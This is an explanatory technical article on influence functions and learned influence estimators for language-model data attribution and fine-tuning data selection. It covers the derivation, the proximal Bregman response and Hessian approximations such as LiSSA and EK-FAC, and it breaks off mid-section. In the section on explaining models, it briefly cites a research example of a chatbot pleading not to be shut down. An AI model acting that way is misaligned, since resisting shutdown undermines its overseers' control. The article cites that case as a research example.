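# Influence functions for language models, and the neural networks trained to estimate them cheaply

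## What influence scores are and why people want them

An influence score is a number that estimates how much one training example affects what a machine-learning model does. Researchers compute influence scores for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to find out which training texts made a model answer as it did and which candidate texts would improve it if it trained on them. Inspecting the model doesn't answer either question, because training mixes the effects of all the examples into the same billions of numbers. One could train the model again without a given text and compare the two versions, but doing so for every text would be far too expensive. Influence scores are attempts to estimate the result of that comparison without retraining the model, and some are much rougher than others.

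### A pool, a target set and the tools for comparing them

In *Neural Networks for Learnable and Scalable Influence Estimation of Instruction Fine-Tuning Data*, Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür (2025) start with a fine-tuning pool of 15,000 training examples. Each example pairs an instruction, such as a request to summarise an email, with a good response. Another 5,000 examples, the target set, represent the behaviour they want. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of general text, and instruction fine-tuning uses pairs like these. The aim is to find a small part of the pool that trains the model about as well as the whole.

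The loss on an example measures how badly the model predicts the response. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each correct token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over the response. A correct token with probability 0.9 contributes about 0.11, and one with probability 0.1 contributes about 2.3.

The gradient of the loss has one entry for each parameter, which is an adjustable number inside the model. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Suppose a model has only two parameters, with a gradient of (2, 1) on some pool example and (1, 1) on some target example. A step of size 0.01 on the pool example moves the parameters by (−0.02, −0.01). The loss on the target example then falls by about 0.03, which is the step size times the dot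 product of the two gradients, 2×1 + 1×1. If the target gradient were (−1, −1), the same step would raise the target loss by about 0.03. Many influence scores build on this dot product.

Each gradient of a model with 8 billion parameters has 8 billion entries. To get gradients short enough to handle, researchers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. They then compute gradients only for the added matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while the two thin matrices that LoRA adds to it hold about 65,000 at a common setting.

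An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, designed so that similar texts have similar lists. The embedding model that Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür use turns each example into 1,024 numbers. Representation similarity, which needs no gradients, scores a pool example by how close its embedding is to a target example's embedding. It can instead compare the language model's internal states when it processes each example.

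A training example's influence on a prediction can differ from what its resemblance to the test example would suggest. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) studied a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Some training images of a 7 made the classifier less confident that a test image of a 7 was a 7. Comparing pixels missed these harmful examples because they had the same label as the test image and overlapped with it.

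Scores from different methods rarely share a scale, so researchers usually compare how the methods rank the examples. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement between two rankings, from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026), for instance, averages each pool example's scores over the whole target set and reports the rank correlation between its predicted order and the order computed from gradients. A high correlation over 15,000 items can still allow considerable error at the very top of the ranking, which matters to someone who wants only the best few hundred examples.

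### Removing one example and training again

Most influence scores have the leave-one-out effect somewhere behind them. It is the change in the model's behaviour when one trains it again without a single example. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of the field, define it as a difference between two losses:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{LOO}}(z, t) = L(t;\ \theta_{\text{without } z}) - L(t;\ \theta_{\text{all}})$$

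Here *z* is the pool example, *t* is the target example, and *θ* is the parameters at the end of training. If the result is positive, removing the pool example raised the loss on the target, so the example had been helping.

Doing this for the whole pool takes 15,001 training runs: one on all the examples and one for each omitted example. If a run took an hour, one machine would need about 20 months. The 5,000 target examples add comparatively little computation, since they require only one evaluation pass per trained model.

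Random choices in training, such as the order in which the model sees the data, make the measurement harder still. Two runs on identical data can differ noticeably in their loss on the same test example, and the effect of one training example in 15,000 may well be smaller than that difference. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the error, but Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs for every example in the pool.

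Even an exact leave-one-out effect can miss the influence that similar examples have together. If the pool contains three nearly identical useful examples, removing one changes little because the other two remain, but removing all three may make the model lose the skill it learned from them. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the combined effect of a related group is often larger than the sum of its members' separate effects.

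### Explaining a model and choosing its data

Influence scores were originally used to explain a model's behaviour after the fact by tracing it to the training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, describe a chatbot that pleads with its user not to shut it down. The model might be splicing together passages from its training text, or it might be drawing on something more like a general picture of the world, and the reply fits either explanation. A list of the most influential training passages is evidence for one or the other. More ordinary uses include finding mislabelled examples and tracing a false or toxic answer to the data behind it. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, built a benchmark that covers toxicity filtering, fact tracing, and the other main use of influence scores, choosing training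 data.

In that use the model one cares about does not exist yet. This creates an awkwardness, because most scores need a model to compute them on, and researchers get round it in different ways. LESS, a widely used method that Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains briefly first. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) sets out the procedure:

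1. Warm the model up with a short round of LoRA training, saving checkpoints along the way.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of every pool and target example and compress it by random projection, which shortens the list while roughly preserving the angles between gradients.
3. For each pair of a pool and a target example, measure how closely the two gradients point the same way, and add up the results over the checkpoints.

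*Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) uses more compute because it fine-tunes the model on the full candidate set before scoring any examples. It then separates the mathematics problems that the model newly gets right from those it newly gets wrong, and scores each training example by its influence on both groups.

The two uses also involve removing very different numbers of examples. Explanation concerns one example, or a handful. In their main trials, Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür keep 30% of the pool, so they drop 10,500 examples at once, and the near-copies problem applies fully. A score could predict the effect of single removals very well and still choose a poor subset. The reverse is also possible, because a rough sense of which examples are relevant may be enough to choose a decent subset but not to explain why a model gave a particular answer.

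Choosing data has two stages, which Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür call data valuation and data selection. Valuation scores each candidate for its usefulness, and selection uses the scores to pick a subset. (Hammoudeh and Lowd use "data valuation" more broadly, to mean the whole study of influence.) Different selection rules can produce different subsets from the same scores. LESS takes the highest-scoring examples, so if the top two are near-copies, it takes both. DELIFT, a 2025 method from Agarwal and other colleagues, feeds its scores into a rule with diminishing returns, under which the second copy adds little once the first is in. A model fine-tuned on a chosen subset may therefore do well because of the selection rule rather than the scores. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür attribute DELIFT's lead over LESS in their own trials to the diminishing-returns rule.

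### From robust statistics to language models

The idea is older than deep learning. Statisticians who fitted lines to data wanted to know how much a single odd observation could change the result. The average of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 is 4, and adding one value of 1,000 raises it to 170, while the median moves only from 4 to 4.5. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, Hampel (1974) gave this sensitivity a general form by treating an estimate as a function of the data's distribution and essentially taking its first derivative. The work belongs to robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay reliable when some of the data are bad.

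Koh and Liang brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017, using methods that avoided the most computationally demanding parts of the calculation. They used them to explain predictions, find errors in datasets, and design training images that would make an image classifier fail. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applied them to text models. Scale remained the obstacle, and according to Grosse and colleagues, the largest models studied this way before 2023 were image models with 300 million parameters. In 2023, they applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

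*A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counts influence functions as one of several families of data attribution methods. Other methods follow the model through its training checkpoints, or train it on many random subsets of the data and work out each example's average contribution.

The most recent methods avoid computing most of the scores. Some use a proxy model, a smaller language model that replaces the target model in the calculation. Others use a learned estimator, a neural network that trains on a limited number of influence scores, or on the outcomes of real retraining runs, and predicts the rest. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) traces learned estimators to work from 2024 and cautions that the data that help a model may change during training, so the estimator may need new scores and more training.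 Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür's method, NN-CIFT, shrinks the estimator to about 205,000 parameters. Kachler and colleagues train a compact text encoder so that the similarity between two embeddings approximates the similarity between two gradients.

### Two meanings of "influence function"

In the strict sense, an influence function is a derivative. Training on the pool minimises the average loss, in which each of the 15,000 examples has a weight of 1/15,000. Add a small extra weight *ε* to one example *z*, let the parameters settle at the new minimum, and look at the loss on a target example *t*. The influence of *z* on *t* is the rate at which that loss changes as *ε* moves away from zero:

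$$\mathcal{I}(z, t) = \left.\frac{d\,L(t;\ \hat\theta_{\epsilon, z})}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon = 0}$$

Removing the example is the same as setting *ε* to −1/15,000, so multiplying the derivative by that number estimates the leave-one-out effect. A formula gives the derivative from the trained model alone, without retraining.

The sign of an influence score often causes confusion because papers use opposite conventions. The derivative is negative for a helpful example, since giving that example more weight lowers the loss on the target. *ZOIF* (2026), a method for selecting fine-tuning data, therefore picks the examples with the lowest values. The 2020 work on text models flips the sign, so a positive score marks an example whose removal would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

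Recent work on instruction data uses the term far more freely. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür write, "Formally, influence functions estimate the value of data," a definition that covers almost any measure of usefulness. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a project on language tutoring, takes the plain dot product of two gradients as its influence function. This is the two-parameter calculation from earlier, known as TracIn, which captures the immediate effect of a training step but leaves out how the rest of the pool would pull the parameters back. *ZOIF* keeps the full formula but applies it to a model that has not settled at a minimum, so it calls the result a "local influence proxy". *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) swaps the roles of the training and validation data and estimates each example's influence from losses alone, without per-example gradients.

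The table sets the strict derivative beside TracIn and the four scores that Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür call influence functions.

| Score | What it measures for a pool example | Uses gradients? | Strict derivative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, strict sense | Rate of change of the target loss as the example's weight grows | Yes | Yes |
| TracIn, single checkpoint | Dot product of the example's gradient and the target's | Yes | No |
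| LESS | How closely the two gradients point the same way | Yes | No |
| DELIFT | Change in the model's performance on the target when the example is in its prompt | No | No |
| DELIFT (SE) | Similarity of the two embeddings | No | No |
| SelectIT | The model's uncertainty about the example, with no target set | No | No |

Looser scores, such as embedding comparisons, may still pick good training data, and experiments can test whether they do. But it is a mistake to treat evidence for one kind of score as evidence for another. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single kind of attribution may give an incomplete view of how the data affected the model, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

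Learned estimators inherit the ambiguity from their training data. NN-CIFT learns to reproduce the last four scores in the table. Only LESS involves gradients, and none of the four is the derivative. A small prediction error therefore shows that the network has closely reproduced the score it was trained on, but does not show whether that score matches what retraining would do.

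## The formula and the assumptions behind it

The formula for the strict influence function, the derivative introduced in the previous section, holds only if training ended at a minimum of the training loss and the loss curves upwards in every direction around that minimum. Large language models usually meet neither condition.

### Deriving the formula

Suppose the pool has *N* examples, and call the average loss on them *J(θ)*. Training has found the parameters *θ̂* that minimise *J*. Now add a small weight *ε* to the loss on one example *z*. The minimum moves to new parameters *θ̂<sub>ε</sub>*, and because the gradient at a minimum is zero,

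$$\nabla J(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z;\ \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

This holds for every small *ε*, so the derivative of the left side with respect to *ε* is also zero. The weight appears twice, once as a multiplier and once inside *θ̂<sub>ε</sub>*. Differentiating both and then setting *ε* to zero gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z;\ \hat\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z;\ \hat\theta)$$

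*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *J*. It has a row and a column for every parameter, and it describes the curvature of the training loss: how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The chain rule then turns the movement of the parameters into a change in the loss on a target example *t*:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, t) = -\,\nabla L(t;\ \hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z;\ \hat\theta)$$

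From right to left, the first factor is the gradient on *z*, which is the push that the extra weight gives to the parameters. The minus sign points this push toward lower loss on *z*. The push tends to be strong when the model fits *z* badly, which is why outliers can dominate the parameters, as Koh and Liang point out. The inverse Hessian divides the push by the curvature, so the parameters move less in steep directions, where even a small move would sharply raise the loss on the other examples, than in flat ones. Koh and Liang describe this factor as the "resistance" of the other training points. The gradient on *t* then converts the movement into a change in the target loss.

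Curvature can change a score greatly. In the two-parameter model from the previous section, the gradients are (2, 1) on the pool example and (1, 1) on the target. Their dot product is 3, of which the first parameter contributes 2. If the loss has a curvature of 4 along the first parameter and 0.1 along the second, dividing each parameter's contribution by its curvature gives 2/4 + 1/0.1 = 10.5, of which the second parameter contributes 10. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), this correction favours influence that is specific to the behaviour under study over changes that disturb the model broadly. When Koh and Liang left the inverse Hessian out of their digit classifier's scores, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7, because pixel values are never negative.

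Removing *z* means setting *ε* to −1/*N*, which cancels the minus sign in the formula. The predicted change in the target loss is therefore the product of the two gradients with the inverse Hessian between them, divided by *N*. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) leaves the minus sign out of the formula, so its scores are positive for helpful examples.

### A mean fitted to three numbers

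We can check the formula by hand on a model with a single parameter, *θ*. If we fit *θ* to the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with a loss of ½(*θ* − *y*)² on each number *y*, the average loss is lowest at the mean, so *θ̂* = 3. The second derivative of each loss is 1, so the Hessian is 1.

At the fitted mean of 3, the gradient for the data point 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the parameter increases at a rate of 3 per unit of weight added to that point. Removing the 6 means adding a weight of −1/3, which gives a predicted change of −1. The mean of the remaining points, 1 and 2, is 1.5, so the actual change is −1.5.

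Now let the target be another 2. Its gradient at the fit is 3 − 2 = 1, and the formula predicts that its loss will fall by 1. The true loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125, a drop of 0.375. The predicted drop would leave a loss of −0.5, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula underestimates the move, and it extends the target loss along a straight line when the loss is really a curve that flattens out near 2.

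Both problems arise because the formula treats removing a third of the data as a tiny change. For a mean of *N* numbers, the predicted change is (*N* − 1)/*N* of the true change. That fraction is two thirds here, but 99.9% with 1,000 numbers. So for a simple model and a large dataset, the formula closely approximates the effect of removing one example.

### A true minimum and a Hessian with an inverse

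The derivation assumed that the gradient was zero. Training a language model until its gradient vanishes would be expensive, and it would also encourage overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training data and does worse on new text. Developers therefore stop earlier. Grosse and colleagues observe that the formula's meaning is then no longer obvious, because there is no minimum for the extra weight to shift.

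Inverting the Hessian can also fail or give misleading results. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, and inverting the matrix means dividing by each of them. Large networks often have more parameters than the data can determine, so the loss is flat in some directions. The eigenvalues for those directions are zero, and the inverse does not exist. If training stopped early, some eigenvalues may also be negative, meaning the loss curves downwards. If the second curvature in the two-parameter example were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the weighted sum would be −9.5 instead of 10.5, and a helpful example would look harmful.

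The usual repair is damping, which adds a small constant *λ* to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal and raises every eigenvalue by *λ*. With damping of 0.4, the curvatures of 4 and 0.1 become 4.4 and 0.5, and the score drops from 10.5 to about 2.5. Damping is equivalent to adding a penalty of (*λ*/2)‖*θ* − *θ̂*‖² to the training objective, which keeps the parameters near their trained values. In the mean example, damping of 1 doubles the curvature and halves the predicted move to −0.5, while the true move is −1.5. The choice of *λ* is therefore part of the score's definition, and heavier damping brings the score closer to a rescaled dot product of the gradients.

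A small constant can't repair a strongly negative eigenvalue. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, found one of about −5 in an image classifier, where a reasonable regularisation constant was around 0.0001. Most work on language models therefore replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian,

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i^{\top}\, H_{\text{out},i}\, J_i$$

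where *J<sub>i</sub>* records how the model's outputs on example *i* respond to each parameter, and *H*<sub>out,*i*</sub> is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. This treats the outputs as linear in the parameters near the trained model. The usual language-model loss curves upwards, or is flat, as a function of the outputs, so *G* has no negative eigenvalues, and any positive damping makes it invertible. (Computing the inverse for billions of parameters takes further approximations.)

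Textbook derivations also assume that the loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere and so has only one minimum. Schioppa and colleagues prove that the formula holds without this assumption. If the gradient is zero at the trained parameters and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero, slightly reweighting the data produces another zero-gradient point nearby, and the formula gives the direction to it. Their more serious objection is that a new training run on the reweighted data may end at a completely different point.

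### Removing many examples at once

The formula is additive: the predicted effect of removing a group on a target loss is the sum of the predictions for its members. In the mean example, when *k* of *N* numbers are removed, the predicted change is (*N* − *k*)/*N* of the true change, regardless of which numbers are removed. The predictions therefore rank groups of equal size correctly, even though they underestimate the size of the change. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür drop 70% of their pool. If the same share of numbers were removed in the mean example, the predicted change would be only 30% of the true change.

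Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, saw a similar pattern when they removed groups of up to 25% of the training data from logistic regression, a convex classifier. The predictions were usually too small but ranked the groups well. To explain this, they compared the influence formula with the more exact one-step Newton approximation, which recomputes the Hessian without the removed examples. In the mean example, removing the 6 leaves a curvature of 2/3, so the Newton step gives −1 divided by 2/3, or −1.5, which is the true move. The Newton step is exact for any squared-error loss of this kind. For other losses, its error depends on how quickly the curvature changes.

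Clusters of similar examples are a problem for the influence formula. While most of a cluster remains, its members limit how far the parameters move, and their curvature is part of *H*. Removing the whole cluster also removes that curvature, but the formula still divides by the old *H*. Recomputing the Hessian for every candidate group would fix this, but the extra computation would defeat much of the purpose of a shortcut. Even the Newton step becomes less accurate as groups grow. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the error for a random group scales roughly as the number of examples removed times the number of parameters, divided by the square of the dataset's size.

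Good ranking isn't guaranteed either. Koh and colleagues prove that the true effect lies between the prediction and a fixed multiple of it when the group consists of copies of one example, or when the effect being measured is on the loss of the removed examples themselves. They also construct counterexamples outside these two cases, and leave open why the ranking is so good on real datasets. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe an extension that adds higher-order terms to capture interactions between the examples in a group. None of these results automatically applies to neural networks.

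### What the formula approximates in a neural network

By 2022, several experiments had found that influence functions poorly predicted the results of retraining neural networks. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) investigated why. They trained a network, removed one random training example, and retrained in stages, changing one feature of the procedure at a time until it matched the influence calculation. They did this for 20 examples per network. At each stage they measured how much the network's outputs on the training data changed.

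The table gives their results for the only language model they tested, a two-layer Transformer trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Today's chatbots use the same architecture at a much larger scale.

| Source of the difference | What causes it | Average distance between outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained parameters end in different places | 57.9 |
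| Proximity gap | Damping holds the parameters near their trained values | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | The original training stopped early, so retraining also continues it | 61.7 |
| Linearisation error | The formula follows a straight line where the true response curves | 5.0 |
| Solver error | An approximate method replaces the exact matrix inverse | 3.3 |

Linearisation and solver error make up about 5% of the total. Bae and colleagues call only these two "errors". They call the other three "gaps" because they reflect a difference in what is being estimated, which more accurate calculation would not remove. For logistic regression, all five were zero to three decimal places.

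They then defined the quantity that remains once the gaps are set aside, the proximal Bregman response function. Let *θ<sup>s</sup>* be the parameters where training stopped, whether or not that was a minimum. To remove *z*, set *ε* to 1/*N* and find the parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s)\ -\ \epsilon\, L(z;\ \theta)\ +\ \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

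The first term keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they were. *D<sub>i</sub>*, the Bregman divergence, is the loss on example *i* minus its linear approximation at the old output. For the squared loss in the mean example, it is half the squared difference between the old and new outputs. The second term favors a higher loss on *z*, and the third is the damping penalty. For squared error and for the usual language-model loss, the first term amounts to training the model on its own earlier predictions instead of the original answers.

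This construction solves the problem of early stopping. When *ε* is zero, the current parameters *θ<sup>s</sup>* minimize the new objective, even if they did not minimize the training loss. The earlier derivation then works again, and the parameters move at a rate of (*G* + *λI*)<sup>−1</sup>∇*L*(*z*) as *ε* grows, where *I* is the identity matrix. This is the damped formula that researchers were already using, except that the sign is positive because *ε* here is weight taken away from *z*.

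Suppose that training on 1, 2 and 6 had stopped at 4 instead of 3. Retraining to convergence without the 6 would bring the parameter to 1.5, a change of −2.5, but −1 of that would have happened if training had continued on all three numbers. The proximal Bregman response, without damping, is calculated as if 4 were the starting optimum, and it moves the parameter to 3, a change of −1. The influence formula predicts a change of −0.67, which underestimates this response but is much closer to it than to the change from retraining.

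Bae and colleagues found the same contrast in five networks trained on handwritten digits. The predicted changes in test loss had a rank correlation of −0.08 to 0.12 with the changes from retraining from scratch, and of 0.52 to 0.99 with the proximal Bregman response. These figures come from few removals and small networks. In the language model, the linearisation and solver errors were also larger, relative to the gaps, than in the image networks. Still, the reinterpretation has become standard. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, states as background that influence functions approximate the proximal Bregman response in neural networks.

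### How long the prediction holds

The proximal Bregman response describes a model whose parameters stay close to their earlier values, but continued training keeps changing them. Schioppa and colleagues proved an upper bound on the distance between two training runs, one on the original loss and one on a slightly reweighted loss. The bound grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates (the sizes of the training steps). If the actual distance grows this fast, a first-order estimate eventually stops being useful, however small the reweighting.

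They tested this on BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned to classify text, and on ResNet, an image classifier. They continued training from an intermediate checkpoint twice, once with extra weight on 16 training examples and once without, keeping the data order and other random choices the same. The distance between the two runs did grow exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. In BERT's slower phase, the fitted growth rate was between 30 and 130 per unit of summed learning rate. At a rate of 100 and a constant learning rate of 0.00002, the distance would grow about sevenfold over 1,000 steps.

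In a second experiment, Schioppa and colleagues measured how well the scores predicted changes in loss. They reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn, continued training, and recorded the loss on 16 test examples after every step. For BERT, the correlation between influence scores and actual changes was high after a few steps, then quickly fell and hovered around zero. For ResNet it was never as high, and it also declined. Since the runs shared all their random choices, noise can't explain the decline. Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions should not be judged by retraining from scratch, and that the scores can at most predict the effect of a limited number of further steps.

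Schioppa and colleagues also identify a flaw in TracIn, the score based on dot products of gradients. TracIn adds up the direct effect of each training step over several checkpoints, but it omits the indirect effects. A change at step 10 alters the parameters at step 11, and therefore every gradient after that. They derive the missing term, which involves the Hessian at each step. TracIn needs less compute because it leaves out the inverse Hessian, but the curvature still affects training.

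### Retraining as a distribution

So far, "the model retrained without *z*" has meant a single model, but training involves random choices, so each run produces a different one. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) argues that the definition of influence should include this randomness. It treats a dataset as determining a probability distribution over trained models, and defines the influence of an example as how that distribution changes when the example is removed.

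One can measure such a difference by the change in average loss on a target, the change in the variance of that loss between runs, or the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The choice can change which example counts as most influential. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, an effect that a score based on averages would have missed.

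Mlodozeniec and colleagues also reinterpret the poor results of leave-one-out tests, describing the tests as noisy rather than broken. Suppose the target loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing an example raises it by 0.001 on average. Reducing the standard error to half of the effect would take about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. The difference between a single pair of runs would be almost entirely noise, so even a perfect estimate of the average effect would correlate poorly with that difference. This is a fair criticism of tests that retrain once per example, but it does not explain the decline that Schioppa and colleagues saw with the randomness held fixed.

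Mlodozeniec and colleagues' main theorem gives influence functions a new justification by relating them to unrolled differentiation, a method that needs more computation because it differentiates through every step of an actual training run. They prove that, as training continues, the unrolled derivative approaches the influence function, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof does not require convexity, but it assumes step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, parameters that settle quickly into a local minimum, non-zero eigenvalues that stay well away from zero, and an example whose gradient has no component in the flat directions. In a small regression task on the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training.

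The theorem is compatible with Schioppa and colleagues' finding that predictions get worse with more training, though the two seem to conflict. The theorem describes the limit of a derivative, for an infinitesimal change in weight and a training run that fully converges. The BERT and ResNet experiments made finite changes and followed ordinary training runs. Language-model training resembles the experiments more closely, since it stops well before it converges.

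When researchers have enough compute, they calculate influence scores on several models trained with different random seeds and average them, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes. Averaging makes the scores depend less on any single training run, but the formula is still a local approximation.

### Is the substitute quantity useful?

Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions don't need exact leave-one-out effects. When training has stopped early, much of the change from retraining comes from training for longer, which obscures what one example did. In the example that stopped at 4, the proximal Bregman response leaves out that extra training. To test its usefulness, they gave random labels to 10% of a set of digit images and ranked all the images by each one's influence on its own loss. The top 20% of the ranking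 contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with about 20% expected from a random selection of the same size. The influence formula did about as well as the proximal Bregman response, which it approximates.

Schioppa and colleagues defend using influence functions for a more limited purpose, correcting wrong predictions, which fits their findings. For each wrong prediction, they relabelled the 50 training examples that most supported it and trained on them for at most 50 more steps. For BERT, this corrected many more errors than relabelling random examples with the same label. For ResNet, where influence scores had predicted changes in loss less well, the success rate rose by only 2% on average.

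Grosse and colleagues rely on the proximal Bregman response in their study of large models. Because the response is a local quantity, they expect it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits, the internal mechanisms that a network builds during training. They checked their calculations against the response itself, but left open how well the response reflects the aspects of training that they ultimately want to understand.

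The defence is strongest for finding mislabelled data or examples relevant to one prediction, because a rough ranking is enough and someone can check the results. It is weaker for choosing fine-tuning data. LESS, for instance, computes the scores after a short warm-up run, but the final model trains on a much smaller pool for many more steps. This changes the data substantially and moves the parameters well away from where the gradients were measured. The ranking may still hold despite both changes, as it did for groups in logistic regression, but the derivation doesn't guarantee it.

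## Why the calculation is expensive and has to be repeated

Nobody could evaluate the influence formula exactly for a large language model, even one that satisfied all the formula's assumptions. A model with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns, or 6.4×10¹⁹ entries. At two bytes each, they would fill 128 million terabytes. A single gradient takes up 16 GB in 16-bit numbers, according to *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024). The gradients for a pool of 15,000 examples take up 240 TB. A graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory could hold five of these gradients, with no room left for the model.

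### Four separate costs

The table breaks the work down for an 8-billion-parameter model, a pool of 15,000 examples and a target set of 5,000.

| Cost | Size without any shortcut |
|---|---|
| Curvature | Inverting a matrix with 6.4×10¹⁹ entries |
| Backward passes | 20,000, one for each pool and target example |
| Storage | 240 TB for the pool's gradients and 80 TB for the targets' |
| Comparisons | 75 million pairs, each a dot product of 8 billion terms |

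A backward pass computes a gradient by working back through the network from the loss to every parameter. Ordinary training runs the same passes but adds up the gradients in each batch, while influence scores need each example's gradient separately. Choe and colleagues estimate that computing these separate gradients for a whole training set takes about as much compute as one epoch of training (one pass through the data). That is feasible for 15,000 fine-tuning examples. For the much larger body of text that a language model is first trained on, they say the cost often exceeds $1 million.

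Because the formula is linear in the target gradient, someone who only wants to know how much each candidate helps the target set as a whole can average the 5,000 target gradients first. This reduces the number of comparisons from 75 million to 15,000, but the result no longer shows which targets a candidate helps. Multiplying the inverse Hessian by the target gradient first also saves work, because the resulting vector can be reused for every candidate in the pool.

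Most of the methods that follow reduce one or two of the four costs, and some of them raise another.

### Getting round the Hessian

Koh and Liang avoided writing out the Hessian by computing only its product with a vector. This product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along the vector, and finding it takes at least as much work as finding a gradient. LiSSA, an iterative algorithm, builds an approximate inverse out of such products. To find (*G* + *λI*)<sup>−1</sup>*v*, where *G* is the Gauss-Newton Hessian and *λ* the damping, it starts from *r*<sub>0</sub> = *v* and repeats

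$$r_j = v + \bigl(I - \alpha(\tilde G + \lambda I)\bigr)\, r_{j-1}$$

*G̃* is an estimate of *G* from a small batch of data, and *α* is a scaling constant. After enough steps, *αr<sub>j</sub>* approximates the answer. For example, with a single parameter, a damped curvature of 0.5, *α* = 1 and *v* = 1, the values of *r<sub>j</sub>* are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2, which is 1 divided by 0.5.

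The constant *α* has to be small enough for the steepest direction, and this makes progress slow in the flat ones. Take the two-parameter model from the previous section, with curvatures of 4 and 0.1 and no damping. Setting *α* to 0.25 settles the steep direction at once, but the flat direction needs about 180 steps to come within 1% of the right value. With *α* = 1, the values for the steep direction run 1, −2, 7, −20 and never settle. According to Grosse and colleagues, accurate results often take thousands of steps, and the whole loop has to run again for every target. Zhou, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *HyperINF*, tested LiSSA on random matrices and found that it converged only in limited circumstances, such as when the matrix came from a large number of samples. (They were proposing a competing method.)

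Grosse and colleagues replaced the loop with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which approximates the matrix itself in a form that is easy to invert. It first ignores curvature between different layers of the network, which leaves one block per layer. These blocks are still too large. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its block has 2.8×10¹⁴ entries and would take up about 560 TB.

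The big saving comes from the structure of a layer's gradient. For one token, the gradient on each weight is one of the 4,096 inputs, *a*, multiplied by one of the 4,096 output gradients, *s*, which record how fast the loss changes with each output. If the inputs vary independently of the output gradients, the block splits into two small factors:

$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}], \qquad S = \mathbb{E}[s s^{\top}]$$

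The Kronecker product, ⊗, multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The inverse of *A* ⊗ *S* is *A*<sup>−1</sup> ⊗ *S*<sup>−1</sup>, so it is enough to invert two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices instead of one with 16.8 million rows. The time to invert a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its number of rows, so inverting the two smaller matrices takes about 34 billion times less work. Applying the result to a gradient, arranged as a matrix *V*, takes two ordinary matrix multiplications, *S*<sup>−1</sup>*VA*<sup>−1</sup>.

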